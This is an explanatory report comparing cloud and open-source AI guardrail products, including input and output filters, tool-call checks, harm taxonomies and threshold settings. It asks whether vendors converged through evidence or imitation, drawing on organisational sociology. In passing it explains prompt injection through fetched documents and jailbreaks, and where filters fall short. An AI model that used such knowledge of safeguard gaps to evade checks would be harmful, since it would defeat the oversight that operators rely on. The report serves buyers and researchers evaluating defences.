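# Why AI Vendors Use Similar Safety Guardrails: Evidence or Imitation

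## What is a guardrail stack, and why ask whether vendors copied it?

Companies that build on artificial intelligence use "guardrail" to mean a check outside the main model that inspects inputs, outputs or tool actions and can flag, alter or block them. The main model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in reply to text. Several guardrails working together around one model or application form a guardrail stack. A business can write its own guardrails or get them from a vendor, which may be a cloud provider, a model developer, a security firm or a project that publishes software frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many of the frameworks now offer similar sets of guardrails. The sets may be similar because the design works, or because the vendors watched one another, had to satisfy the same customers and rules, or had few other places to put a filter.

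### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's chatbot to find a late order and send it to a new address. The customer sees only the request and the reply, but in between, the shop's software may run checks at four points and keep a record of each.

The input filter comes first. It receives the text that the customer typed, and in some products it receives nothing else. Google's filtering service, for example, screens each prompt separately and keeps no history of the conversation, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. The filter looks for abuse, private data such as card numbers, and attacks on the model such as jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model give help that it should refuse. It can pass the text on, remove part of it or stop it. Amazon's service runs the shop's chosen checks in parallel to reduce the wait, according to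 AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If the input fails any check, the customer gets a message that the shop wrote in advance, and Amazon does not charge for the main model.

The customer's message is harmless, so it goes to the model along with the shop's instructions. To find the order, the model needs a tool, which is other software it can operate, here the shop's order database. The model produces a tool call, which names the tool and gives the data to send.

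A second check can run here. Microsoft lets customers scan the proposed action and its data before anything reaches the tool, though it still labels its guardrails for tool-using systems a preview. This check has more possible outcomes than a check on a chat message. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual for one software framework, lists five: allow the call, block it, redact it, have the model try again, or hold it until somebody approves. LangChain's *Guardrails*, from the maker of another framework, gives an example in which searches run automatically, but sending an email or deleting a database needs a person's approval. At the furniture shop, the lookup would run at once, and the change of address might need approval from a member of staff.

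The database then returns the order record, which the stack can also check because it may contain text that a stranger typed, and the model will read it. The stranger could use that text for prompt injection, which is an attempt to override the instructions of a model's developer or user by placing other instructions in text the model reads. For the same reason, NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which documents the chipmaker's guardrail software, includes a separate check on documents that an application fetches for the model to consult.

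The output filter comes last and receives the finished answer. It can let the answer through, mask a phone number in it, or replace all of it with a stock reply. Chatbots usually show their answers as they produce them, which makes filtering harder because half of an email address may reach the screen before the other half exists. LangChain's filter for private data therefore holds back the most recent 128 characters of each block of text until more arrives or the block ends. According to NVIDIA, input and output filters are the most common checks.

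Logging runs alongside all of this and can record which check fired and what triggered it. Google Cloud offers a log-only mode that notes violations but lets the requests through, so a company can see how many customers a new setting would block before enforcing it. Logs and incident reports also provide data on how often AI systems go wrong and in what way, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by a large international panel. But Google's service stores nothing that it screens unless the customer turns logging on, and the customer then chooses where the records go. So the companies that buy a filter tend to hold the best evidence of what it does among real users, and rival vendors and outside researchers cannot normally read it.

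### What does the judging

The chatbot may also decline a request with no guardrail involved. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, for instance by having people rate the model's answers and adjusting the model towards those they rate well. These refusals are part of the model's own behaviour, while guardrails sit around the model. *DecipherGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, points out that the same guardrail can therefore serve many different models without modification, and that it acts when the application runs, whereas trained defences don't change after training. This matters to the furniture shop, which cannot retrain the model it rents but can put a filter in front of it.

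A customer who sees an apology can't tell whether it came from the model or the filter, which complicates any claim about what the filter achieves. If a vendor counts every harmful request that received no harmful answer, it may be crediting its filter with refusals the model would have produced anyway.

Trained refusal has a particular weakness once a model can act. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that a model can assess dangerous words because they are in its inputs, but that the danger of an action depends on whether the user had the authority to request it, which the inputs do not contain. In the change of address example, the tool call is the same whether the order belongs to the customer or to a neighbour. This is a good argument for a check at the point of action, but not for using an ordinary hate-and-violence filter there, since that filter also lacks information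 about who owns the order.

The simplest guardrails are fixed rules, such as a list of banned words or a pattern that matches email addresses. LangChain's rule for card numbers also applies the arithmetic check that genuine card numbers satisfy, so it can ignore other long numbers. Rules are fast and predictable and take little computing power, but they miss anything that depends on meaning.

A guard model is a machine-learning model trained or prompted to judge whether text is harmful or is an attack. Many guard models are small and trained only for this task. They take in text and return a category or a score, usually based on a harm taxonomy, which is the list of categories, such as hate or violence, that the guardrail should detect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, groups these trained classifiers with simpler statistical tests, including one that flags a prompt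 when a language model assigns its wording too low a probability.

A company can also ask a general-purpose LLM to judge the text. LangChain's sample code sends the chatbot's answer to a second model with an instruction to reply only "SAFE" or "UNSAFE", and substitutes a refusal if the reply is "UNSAFE". An LLM judge can catch things that a word list would miss, but it requires another model call for every answer. Companies can easily combine these approaches. One LangChain example filters input with a word list, redacts email addresses in both input and output, requires a person to approve outgoing mail, and has an LLM judge the final answer.

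### Two ways to be wrong

A guardrail can miss something harmful or stop something harmless. The detection rate is the share of harmful or attacking inputs that it flags, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Take an invented day at the shop, with 10,000 messages of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
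|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The filter caught 90 of the 100 harmful messages, so its detection rate is 90% and its miss rate is 10%. It also flagged 198 of the 9,900 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 2%. More than two thirds of the 288 flagged messages were therefore harmless. Harmful messages are rare in this example, so even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces most of the alarms.

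The two rates also move together. Google Cloud lets customers choose how confident the filter must be before it flags anything, and warns that a lower threshold catches more violations but may produce more false positives. A filter that flagged every message would have a detection rate of 100%, but it would also flag every harmless message. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a vendor that quotes only a detection rate.

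The rates also mean little until someone has decided what counts as harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark for comparing guardrails, labels a harmless question written in the style of a jailbreak as harmless, because it is meant to measure how well guardrails detect harmful intent. A tester who cared about the style would label the same question an attack, so a filter that flagged it would be wrong under *BELLS-O* but right under that tester's labels.

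Guardrails also differ in speed and cost. Waibl and colleagues give the example of two checks. One detects 95% of harmful inputs but costs a dollar a call and adds three seconds, while the other detects 90%, costs a tenth of a cent and takes a tenth of a second. For a chatbot with many customers, the cheaper check may be the only option.

### Four explanations for the resemblance

Convergence is growing similarity between vendors. It can occur in functions, as when two vendors both sell an input filter; in harm taxonomies, as when both screen for hate and violence; or in components, as when both run the same guard model. These degrees of similarity may have different causes. The similarity may also be only partial, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers apply different safeguards and that their approaches to technical risk vary widely.

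Where vendors have converged on a design, the question is whether they chose it because someone had shown that it reduces harm, or for reasons that would have applied even if it didn't.

Shared evidence is the explanation most flattering to the vendors. Under this explanation, tests or records of real incidents showed that input and output filters prevent harm with tolerable drawbacks, and each vendor drew that conclusion from the evidence.

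A vendor can imitate a rival without any such results. For example, it might see the rival advertise a jailbreak filter and add one for fear of looking careless without it. This can be reasonable, particularly if the rival researched its filter carefully, but it adds no new information about whether the filter works.

Shared outside pressure can make products alike even if their makers never look at each other. Laws, technical standards and customers' purchasing requirements can all call for the same features, and so can less formal documents. For example, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten chief risks in LLM applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection topped the list in August 2026 for the third year running, although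 recorded incidents remain fairly few. A vendor whose customers read that list has a reason to sell a prompt-injection filter whatever its rivals do. Sociologists use the term institutional isomorphism for the process by which organisations in one field become alike, whether through imitation, rules or shared professional norms.

A shared engineering problem may explain much of the similarity without any copying. A company that reaches a model only over a network has access to the text that goes in and comes out, but not to the computation in between. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which proposes detecting harm from a model's internal states instead, concedes that separate input and output filters are the best anyone can do without that access. Engineers working independently could well end up with the same two filters. This explains where the filters sit, but it doesn't show that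 they catch much.

Each of these explanations can be true of a different part of the same product. Engineering might determine where the checks go, a regulation might supply some of the harm categories, a competitor's launch might determine the release date, and evidence might guide the choice of guard model. Anyone who attributes everything to one cause would need to rule out the others for each feature.

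Whether vendors copied the guardrail stack matters most to people who cannot test the products themselves. Waibl and colleagues find that practitioners have no reliable basis for comparing guardrails, and that existing benchmarks are often biased towards vendors. Such a buyer will be tempted to assume that so many large firms are unlikely to all be wrong.

How good that reasoning is depends on how the vendors decided. Suppose a vendor that runs its own trials has an 80% chance of adopting a design that works and a 40% chance of adopting one that doesn't. Each such adoption doubles the odds that the design works, so ten vendors deciding independently multiply the odds by 1,024. If one vendor ran trials and the other nine copied it without checking, the ten adoptions together only double the odds. If a law or a customer's checklist would have forced all ten to add the feature anyway, their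 adoption doesn't change the odds. Real vendors fall somewhere between these cases, but the market looks the same from outside in all of them.

A copied safeguard is not necessarily a bad one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filtering inputs and outputs as a very effective way to reduce accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past it. It also finds limited evidence on how well safeguards perform across the many real uses of AI, and describes best practice as not yet established. Vendors' own documentation does not supply the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on how they manage AI risks, which found that few published their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world results.

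Regulators have a further reason to be careful, because their guidance can change why vendors adopt a design. If a regulator treats the common design as the mark of a responsible company and writes it into guidance, vendors will adopt it to comply. More vendors will then use the design, but its popularity will be weaker evidence of whether the filters work.

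## How similar are the vendors' safety stacks?

Vendors' safety stacks can be similar in what they do, how they categorize harms, or which components they use, but feature lists mostly describe what they do. A reader comparing these lists could therefore think two products are alike when they define abuse very differently, or miss that two brands use the same classifier.

### Three cloud products compared

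Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails as part of Bedrock, its platform for running AI models. Microsoft includes guardrails in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Google Cloud sells Model Armor, which also works for applications that run on other companies' clouds. AWS's *Create your guardrail* and the equivalent documentation from Microsoft and Google Cloud describe each product as a set of filters that customers switch on and adjust. One filter, the grounding check, compares an answer with the documents it should be based on, to catch statements that the model made up.

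| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Foundry guardrails | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of inspection | Prompts and responses; tool calls and results through a separate interface or gateway | User input and final output; for agents, also tool calls and results (preview) | Prompts and responses, including some files and images |
| Harm categories | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material |
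| Attack detection | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, attempts to extract the developer's instructions | Attacks by the user; attacks hidden in documents | Jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| Personal data | Detects, blocks or masks | Detects, blocks or redacts (preview) | Detects; masks in the advanced setup |
| Grounding check | Yes, plus a check that the answer is relevant | Yes, for models but not agents (preview) | None listed |
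| Custom rules | Banned topics, word lists, text patterns, logical policies | Word lists | Custom topics, templates for sensitive data |
| Harm thresholds | Confidence; severity in a newer interface | Severity | Confidence |

Some of these cells hide large differences. Amazon's newer interface recognises 31 types of personal data, including email addresses and phone numbers, according to *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026), an Amazon article reposted by HKU SPACE. Google's basic setup looks for six types, all of them financial or tax numbers, US social security numbers or Google Cloud credentials. If the furniture shop's chatbot gave one customer's email address to another, Amazon's filter would have a category for it. To look for email addresses on Google's service, the shop would need the advanced setup, where customers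 can use templates to specify which data to find.

Checks on tool use differ in how much work they leave to the customer. Amazon's guardrails apply at the model's boundary by default, and AWS explains that tool use falls outside that boundary by design. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes how developers can add checks before a tool runs and after it returns, but this interface only returns scores, so the developer's own code has to do any blocking. Customers can instead route an agent's tool traffic through a gateway and run the guardrails there, an option that AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced in June. Microsoft offers checks before and after tool calls as guardrail settings, but customers have to select them, and they are available only for agents developed in Microsoft's own agent service. In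 one Microsoft example, an agent scans the user's message and the final answer for violence, but not its tool calls, because nobody added that control.

Defaults differ as well, so two businesses offered very similar filters could end up with very different protection. Microsoft gives its models a default guardrail, and only customers it has approved can turn off the harm filters on the models it sells directly. Amazon's customers build their own guardrail, which must contain at least one filter of their choice. Google keeps its filter for child sexual abuse material permanently on and lets an organisation set a minimum for the rest.

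### Frameworks and open tools

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers attach checks to inputs, outputs and tool calls. Other software frameworks, including NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and LangChain, offer checks in much the same places.

But a framework often provides only the place for a check, and the developer decides what goes there. In LangChain's example of an LLM judge, the developer writes the instruction defining what counts as unsafe. Two LangChain applications could therefore run the same checks at the same points but block different content. Counting frameworks with an "output guardrail" shows that the function is common, but provides very little information about the taxonomy.

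Meta's Llama Guard, by contrast, is a family of guard models that developers can download and run themselves. The models come with a taxonomy of unsafe content but without the surrounding software. NVIDIA, which hosts Llama Guard 4 for its customers, says the model reads text and images, labels them safe or unsafe, and names the categories that unsafe content violates. It can check prompts, responses or both. Meta has a separate classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, for attacks on the model. Llama Guard has a privacy category but doesn't mask personal data or compare answers with source documents, so a developer who wanted all the features Amazon offers would have to find the rest elsewhere.

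### Do they mean the same harms?

All three cloud products filter hate and sexual content, but their lists differ beyond that. A message that mocks somebody's weight would count as hate under Microsoft's definitions, which include attacks on body size. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines hate in terms of identities such as race, religion and gender, so the message fits better under insults. Google would probably call it harassment. All three might block it, but a customer who had turned down only the hate filter would get different results from each.

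Other requests have no obvious place in some vendors' lists. Asking how to run a card scam falls under Amazon's misconduct category, which covers fraud and other crime, and probably under Google's dangerous content category, but it doesn't clearly fit any of Microsoft's four categories. Microsoft has a self-harm category, which neither Amazon nor Google lists by name, although their broader categories may catch some of the same messages.

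A more detailed list comes from MLCommons, an industry association that grew out of a project to compare the speed of machine-learning systems. Its AILuminate benchmark tests how chatbots respond to prompts that ask for something hazardous. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, define 12 hazards:

- five physical ones: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
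- five non-physical ones: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy;
- two that depend on the setting, which are sexual content and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law.

The definitions concern what a response does. A chatbot may describe a violent crime, for example, but fails the test if it helps with, encourages or endorses one. Whoever applies the standard can leave out sexual content or specialised advice where it poses no hazard, such as when a product is meant to provide sexual content.

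Llama Guard 4 includes all 12 hazards on this list, often in nearly the same words, and adds two categories. One covers abuse of code interpreters, which let a model run programs. The other covers elections, which MLCommons treats as a kind of specialised advice.

Even here, categories with the same heading can have different rules. Llama Guard's elections category covers false information about how, when or where to vote. MLCommons' rule on election information requires a disclaimer, whether or not the information is accurate. A chatbot that gave the correct polling date without a disclaimer would therefore break only MLCommons' rule, while one that gave the wrong date with a disclaimer would break only Llama Guard's. Llama Guard also counts help with prostitution as a sex-related crime, while MLCommons doesn't include prostitution among its examples.

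The benchmark and Meta's filter also drew on each other. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) describes a trial version that had 13 hazard categories and tested seven of them. *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (AIwire, 2024) reports that MLCommons used Meta's Llama Guard, adapted to the benchmark's categories, to judge the chatbots' answers. Meta then based the categories of its later filter on the benchmark's taxonomy. For version 1.0, MLCommons switched to a panel of several models, because a single off-the-shelf judge might favour its developer's own systems. It keeps the panel's membership secret so that nobody can install the judge as a filter and get a perfect score.

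People from many companies worked on the list. The 2025 paper has co-authors from Meta, NVIDIA, Google, Intel and Cohere, but none who gives Amazon or Microsoft as an affiliation. Firms don't always adopt the taxonomies they help to write. Meta adopted this one, but Google's Model Armor has five harm categories of its own.

Companies other than Meta also use the MLCommons list. Akka makes software for building AI agents, and its *Hazard reference* uses MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark as the main taxonomy for labelling rules and test cases. Mozilla.ai publishes a library that provides a single interface to many guard models. Its page on *Llama Guard* attributes all 14 of the model's categories to MLCommons, but the benchmark has only 12. Products that cite MLCommons therefore don't necessarily use the same list.

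Ghosh and colleagues developed the taxonomy to classify hazardous content in chatbots' responses and to help people label those responses consistently. They also caution that they did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm. A filter built around it may therefore sort text consistently but still screen for categories that cause little harm in a particular business. A furniture shop, for instance, has much more reason to screen for private addresses than for content about nerve gas.

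Guard models in general have not settled on this list either. The documentation for Llama Guard 4 does not compare it with competing models, on the grounds that they typically follow different safety policies. This is a convenient reason for a vendor to omit competitors' scores, but the cloud products' categories suggest that differing policies are a real obstacle to comparison.

### One filter under several brands

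Some products resemble each other because they use the same filter. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, offers guardrails against harmful content, leaks of intellectual property and attacks by users. According to UiPath (2026), all three run on Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service, so UiPath's harm filter covers Microsoft's four categories of hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Microsoft's own Foundry guardrails use classifiers from the same service.

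Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, has a looser arrangement. Its customers can connect Azure's harm filter and attack detector to Writer's control panel, but they must have an Azure subscription and supply their own access key. Similarly, Bifrost, a gateway between applications and AI models, lets customers plug in Amazon's guardrails, including its categories of hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct.

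Counting vendors can overstate the evidence for a guardrail. Microsoft chose the four harms that Foundry, UiPath and a Writer account with Azure connected all filter, so they represent one decision, not three. UiPath's choice of supplier counts as separate evidence only if UiPath tested the alternatives first.

Open guard models also share components, because developers can download one and train it further. In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started from the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained it on labelled conversations and on larger language models' written explanations of the labels. They describe AegisGuard as another model built on Llama Guard, using a method that adjusts far fewer parameters. AegisGuard's lead author, Shaona Ghosh of NVIDIA, is also the first author of the AILuminate paper.

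Guard models with a common ancestor are still not quite the same component, because retraining can change a model's decisions a great deal. ThinkGuard's accuracy on one dataset was 81%, compared with 65% for Llama Guard 3, the model it started from, although ThinkGuard had an advantage because it had trained on examples from that dataset. Finding out which of the parent's mistakes remain requires testing the retrained model, not just knowing its ancestry.

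Guard models can share training data too. Wen and colleagues note that earlier work on Llama Guard 2 had also used BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and responses that people have labelled for harm. This overlap is harder for a buyer to notice than a mention of Azure in the release notes.

### Where the products part ways

Amazon offers a check unlike any of the filters that Microsoft and Google list. Suppose the furniture shop accepts returns within 30 days, but only if the customer hasn't assembled the furniture. The shop uploads its policy, and Amazon's software turns it into logical rules with variables, such as the number of days since delivery and whether the item is assembled. If the chatbot tells a customer to return an assembled table, language models translate that answer into values for the variables, and the software can then prove that it contradicts the policy.

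The proof's reliability depends on the translation and the rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim they can submit homework late. The check might accept the claim if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. The check also works only in US English and reports its findings without blocking anything. Still, it is a different kind of tool from a classifier that estimates whether text resembles past examples of harm.

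Microsoft's spotlighting, which is still in preview, is another safeguard that doesn't use a classifier. To prevent prompt injection through documents, it encodes them before the main model reads them, marking them as less trustworthy than the user's own words. Microsoft leaves it off by default and warns that it makes documents longer, which can raise costs or exceed the model's input limit. Models also occasionally mention the encoding to users who didn't ask about it.

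Microsoft and Amazon take different approaches to agent safety. Microsoft says its task adherence feature, also in preview, checks whether a proposed action, tool call or output matches the agent's assigned goals. Amazon lets customers write explicit rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each request against the rules and allows or denies it. Customers can write the rules in ordinary language, and Amazon's software converts them into Cedar, the company's open-source policy language.

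If a customer of the furniture shop asked to redirect a neighbour's order, a task-adherence check could reasonably allow the change, since the user requested it. A written rule could prevent this by requiring that the order belong to the customer's account, but only if the shop writes that rule and the gateway receives the account details. A rule also helps little with an unexpected action that nobody prohibited, and comparing the action with the user's request might work better there.

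Google's distinctive feature is a scan for malicious web addresses. Model Armor checks up to 256 addresses in a prompt or response, so a chatbot that summarises a web page doesn't pass on a link to a phishing site. A hate-and-violence classifier can miss such a link because the sentence containing it may be polite. Microsoft has filters for copyrighted text and code. When the code filter finds a match, Microsoft can supply the public repository where the code appears and its licence.

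Some of these differences probably reflect the technology each company already had. For example, Google's personal-data filter uses a separate Google Cloud service for finding sensitive data, and Amazon built its agent rules on its own policy language. Companies copying each other's feature lists would have less reason to differ in these ways, although they could still copy the common features and use their existing technology for the rest.

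### What "High" means

All three clouds offer harm filter settings called Low, Medium and High, or close variants of those names. Of these settings, High blocks the most on Amazon but the least on Google and Microsoft.

Amazon's setting is the strength of the filter. The software rates the likelihood that a message is harmful as a confidence level, and AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* specifies that High strength blocks messages rated harmful at low, medium or high confidence. Google also uses confidence levels, but its setting is the minimum level at which a message is flagged, so High flags only near-certain violations. Microsoft's setting is also a minimum, but for severity, meaning how bad the content is.

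Text can score high on confidence and low on severity, or the reverse. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate. A filter that measures confidence could score this as almost certainly an insult and block it even when set to block only high-confidence cases, while Microsoft's filter, which measures severity, would allow it at the Medium setting. An ambiguous remark that might be a serious threat would be high in severity if it is one, but the filter's confidence that it is one would be low.

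Microsoft's High setting flags only the most severe content, which makes it the most permissive setting short of turning the filter off. Microsoft's own guidance defines High correctly but labels it the most restrictive setting. Microsoft also advises customers to start with restrictive settings by choosing higher severity thresholds and to lower them later. A customer who followed that advice would start with the least filtering and add more, the opposite of what Microsoft intends.

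The gap between Amazon and Microsoft has narrowed. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced an interface that returns numerical scores, which measure severity for harmful content and attacks but confidence for personal data. Microsoft returns only a yes or no for attacks. Adjusting each product until it wrongly blocks the same share of harmless messages would give a fairer comparison than using settings with the same name.

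### How much convergence there is

The vendors' safety stacks are most alike in what they do. All three clouds screen prompts and responses for harmful content, detect attacks, look for personal data and let customers add rules. Grounding checks and built-in options for inspecting tool calls are common but not universal, and some features are rarer still. The frameworks offer checks at many of the same points, but this similarity is fairly limited where the developer has to supply the filter.

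The vendors' taxonomies are much less similar. Hate and sexual content are the only harm categories that appear by name in all three clouds' lists, and the three define hate differently. Llama Guard and AILuminate share most of a taxonomy, as do products that adopt either of them, but only part of the market uses it.

Some vendors share safety components extensively, while others have no documented sharing. UiPath uses Microsoft's filters, Writer and Bifrost connect to filters from the large clouds, and several open guard models descend from Llama Guard. Documentation from Amazon, Microsoft and Google doesn't show that any two of them use the same harm classifier. Their classifiers could still share training data or derive from the same earlier model. Vendors rarely have to disclose such links, so the known cases are a minimum.

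## Why do organisations adopt the same practices, and how can learning be told from copying?

Sociologists were studying why organisations resemble one another long before AI guardrails existed. They looked at hospitals, colleges and city governments, where a practice had often spread from a few organisations to most, and asked who adopted it, when, and whether it did any good. Much the same questions apply to guardrail vendors, although they are a different sort of organisation.

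### Three pressures towards sameness

In the best-known account, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) describe a paradox in which managers who rationally try to change their organisations make them increasingly alike. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main source of this similarity. Competition can also make organisations alike, because firms with worse methods lose money and close. Their theory is about organisational fields, each made up of the organisations in a recognisable line of activity, including producers, suppliers, customers and regulators. For guardrails, the field would include cloud providers, makers of frameworks, the businesses that buy from them and the bodies that publish security advice.

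Coercive isomorphism occurs when organisations conform, even without a law, to pressure from others that control something they need, such as money or permission to operate. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* recounts how DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants at WNET, a New York public television station that relied on government funding. The Reagan administration had slashed that funding, and the station was under pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. The theory predicts that this pressure grows with dependence. A guardrail vendor that earned most of its revenue from three banks would probably build whatever the banks' security departments asked for, while a vendor with thousands of small customers could ignore any one of them.

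Mimetic isomorphism comes from uncertainty. When managers don't know which methods produce which results, or can't agree on what result they want, they model their organisation on one that seems successful. They may do this deliberately, or pick up the model from a consultant or new employee without knowing where it began. DiMaggio and Powell expected more imitation where technology is poorly understood and goals are ambiguous, and faster convergence where managers can see only a few organisational models to choose from. Guardrails fit this description fairly well, because vendors disagree about what counts as hate, buyers have no reliable way to compare products, and a handful of very large companies are much more visible than the rest.

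Normative isomorphism comes from professions. People who took similar degrees, attend the same conferences and move between the same employers develop a common idea of competent work. An engineer can therefore reproduce a design without looking at a rival's product. Software engineers have long learned to check untrusted input before a program acts on it, so an engineer asked to secure a chatbot might put a filter in front of it out of habit. The habit works well in ordinary software, where a programmer can specify exactly what a valid date or card number looks like. Nobody can specify harmless English in the same way, so that success is only weak evidence that a filter will work for a chatbot. DiMaggio and Powell expected normative pressure to be greatest where employers hire by credentials and managers are active in trade and professional associations.

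In this theory, all three processes can spread a practice without any evidence that it makes an organisation more efficient, but the practice may still be useful. An organisation may also do better after conforming, because customers, recruits and funders find a familiar kind of organisation easier to deal with. The three pressures can overlap. A bank's purchasing checklist is coercive for the vendor that has to satisfy it, but the people who wrote it may have relied on their professional training or copied the market leader's feature list.

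*Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007), a meta-analysis of many earlier studies, found strong support for mimetic pressure but mixed support for coercive and normative pressure. This is much stronger evidence that organisations follow one another than of why they do. Researchers often measure mimetic pressure by counting how many similar organisations have already adopted a practice, and that count would predict adoption whether managers were copying earlier adopters or learning from their results.

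### Adopting a practice for show

An earlier paper, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), had explained why conforming might benefit an organisation even when a practice doesn't work. Meyer and Rowan observed that modern societies share many beliefs about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a planning office, and called these beliefs myths. The beliefs needn't be false, but people take them for granted and don't check them case by case. An organisation that builds them into its structure gains legitimacy, meaning that others accept it as proper and competent. Legitimacy then brings resources, stability and a better chance of survival.

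But following the formal structure can interfere with the work. A school that enforced every official procedure might have little time left to teach. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations handle this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure for outsiders to see while daily work proceeds separately. They also expected such organisations to avoid close inspection, which would reveal that daily work did not match the formal structure.

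A company that installed a guardrail, set it to record violations without blocking them and never read the records could truthfully tell customers that it had a guardrail. This would be decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense. A practice can also be decoupled from its purpose. Another company might turn on every filter, check the logs daily and respond promptly to alarms, yet suffer as much harm as before because the filters missed the dangerous cases. An auditor who checked only whether each company followed its own policy would notice the first company's unread records but miss the second company's problem.

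Meyer and Rowan contrasted organisations that depend on following institutional rules with those that depend mainly on technical production and exchange, where customers can judge the output. A guardrail looks like a technical product, but buyers can judge only parts of it. They notice delays and cost, and they soon hear about false positives because blocked customers complain. Misses are much harder to notice, since somebody who gets harmful help from a chatbot has no reason to report it. Market discipline should therefore work fairly well on a guardrail's speed and false-positive rate but poorly on its detection rate, where vendors have the most room to adopt practices for appearance.

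Success stories can make this worse. Mark Zbaracki's study of total quality management (TQM), a method in which staff systematically look for and remove the causes of errors, used in-depth interviews in several organisations. According to AcaWiki's *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management*, the study compared what people said about the method with what they did. Zbaracki (1998) found that managers heard optimistic accounts of TQM, built their own programmes on them, and then selected from their experience to produce another optimistic account. The published accounts became more favourable than anyone's actual results. Vendors' customer stories could accumulate in the same way, in which case twenty of them would provide little more evidence than one.

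### How standards gain authority

Practices also spread because somebody writes them down as a standard. Standards are explicit, written rules, like laws, but in principle nobody has to follow them. Brunsson and Jacobsson (2000), in *A World of Standards*, point out that many experts, consultants and organisations, often self-appointed, try to persuade firms and even states that they would benefit from following such rules. It is not obvious why powerful organisations so often agree.

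One answer is that standards fill a gap in authority. *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010), a review of the field, draws on Brunsson and Jacobsson's idea that standards can coordinate behaviour where no state or organisation is strong enough to give orders. Standards can also replace trust in experts. A buyer who can't judge an engineer's opinion of a filter can still check whether the filter appears on a list of recommended controls. Buyers then defer to the list, and later ones may never ask what the experts knew when they wrote it.

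Firms have other reasons to comply. *Standards for Global Markets* (2010) mentions social and political pressure as well as economic incentives, and notes that laws and regulations increasingly adopt voluntary standards, which makes them binding. Timmermans and Epstein add that ignoring a product standard can become costly because everybody else follows it. They also note that a standard can spread by being built into a tool. Statistical significance testing, for instance, spread through sociology largely because software packages included it. A developer whose framework includes an output filter by default likewise adopts it without deciding to.

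Economists tend to emphasise coordination. *Standardization Cycles* (2012) contrasts their interest in network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, with sociologists' interest in politics and norms. In the classic case, railway companies could not form a national network until they agreed on a track width, so each had a good reason to match the others whichever width was best. AI vendors have much less need to match each other's guardrails, because the furniture shop's filter works no better when a bookshop has the same one. Harm taxonomies are a partial exception, because shared categories make products easier for testers to compare.

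Timmermans and Epstein sort standards into four types. Design standards specify a product's features, terminological standards fix the meaning of words, procedural standards lay down steps, and performance standards specify outcomes. For guardrails, a requirement to have an input filter would be a design standard, a common harm taxonomy would be a terminological standard, and a requirement to test the filter before each release would be a procedural standard. A performance standard might require the filter to flag at least 90% of the harmful prompts in a test and wrongly flag no more than 2% of the harmless ones. Vendors could agree on the features, vocabulary and procedure without anyone finding out how much harm the filter prevents.

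According to Timmermans and Epstein, a standard is not necessarily the cheapest, safest or most reliable option unless its makers explicitly aim at efficiency or safety. It may be the lowest common denominator, a compromise, the preference of the strongest party, or a record of what most firms already do. The makers of standards for AI safeguards do aim at safety, but they may have little to go on except current practice. If they turn that practice into a standard, the standard will look like an independent endorsement but add no new evidence that the practice works.

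Firms can adopt a standard without changing how they work, as some did with the quality-management standard ISO 9000. By 2006 more than 775,000 firms worldwide had certificates, a great success by the usual measure. But Timmermans and Epstein report research on Japan in which many companies complied only formally, paying for the audit as a marketing move without changing their management. Some officials regarded the certificate as an "empty shell".

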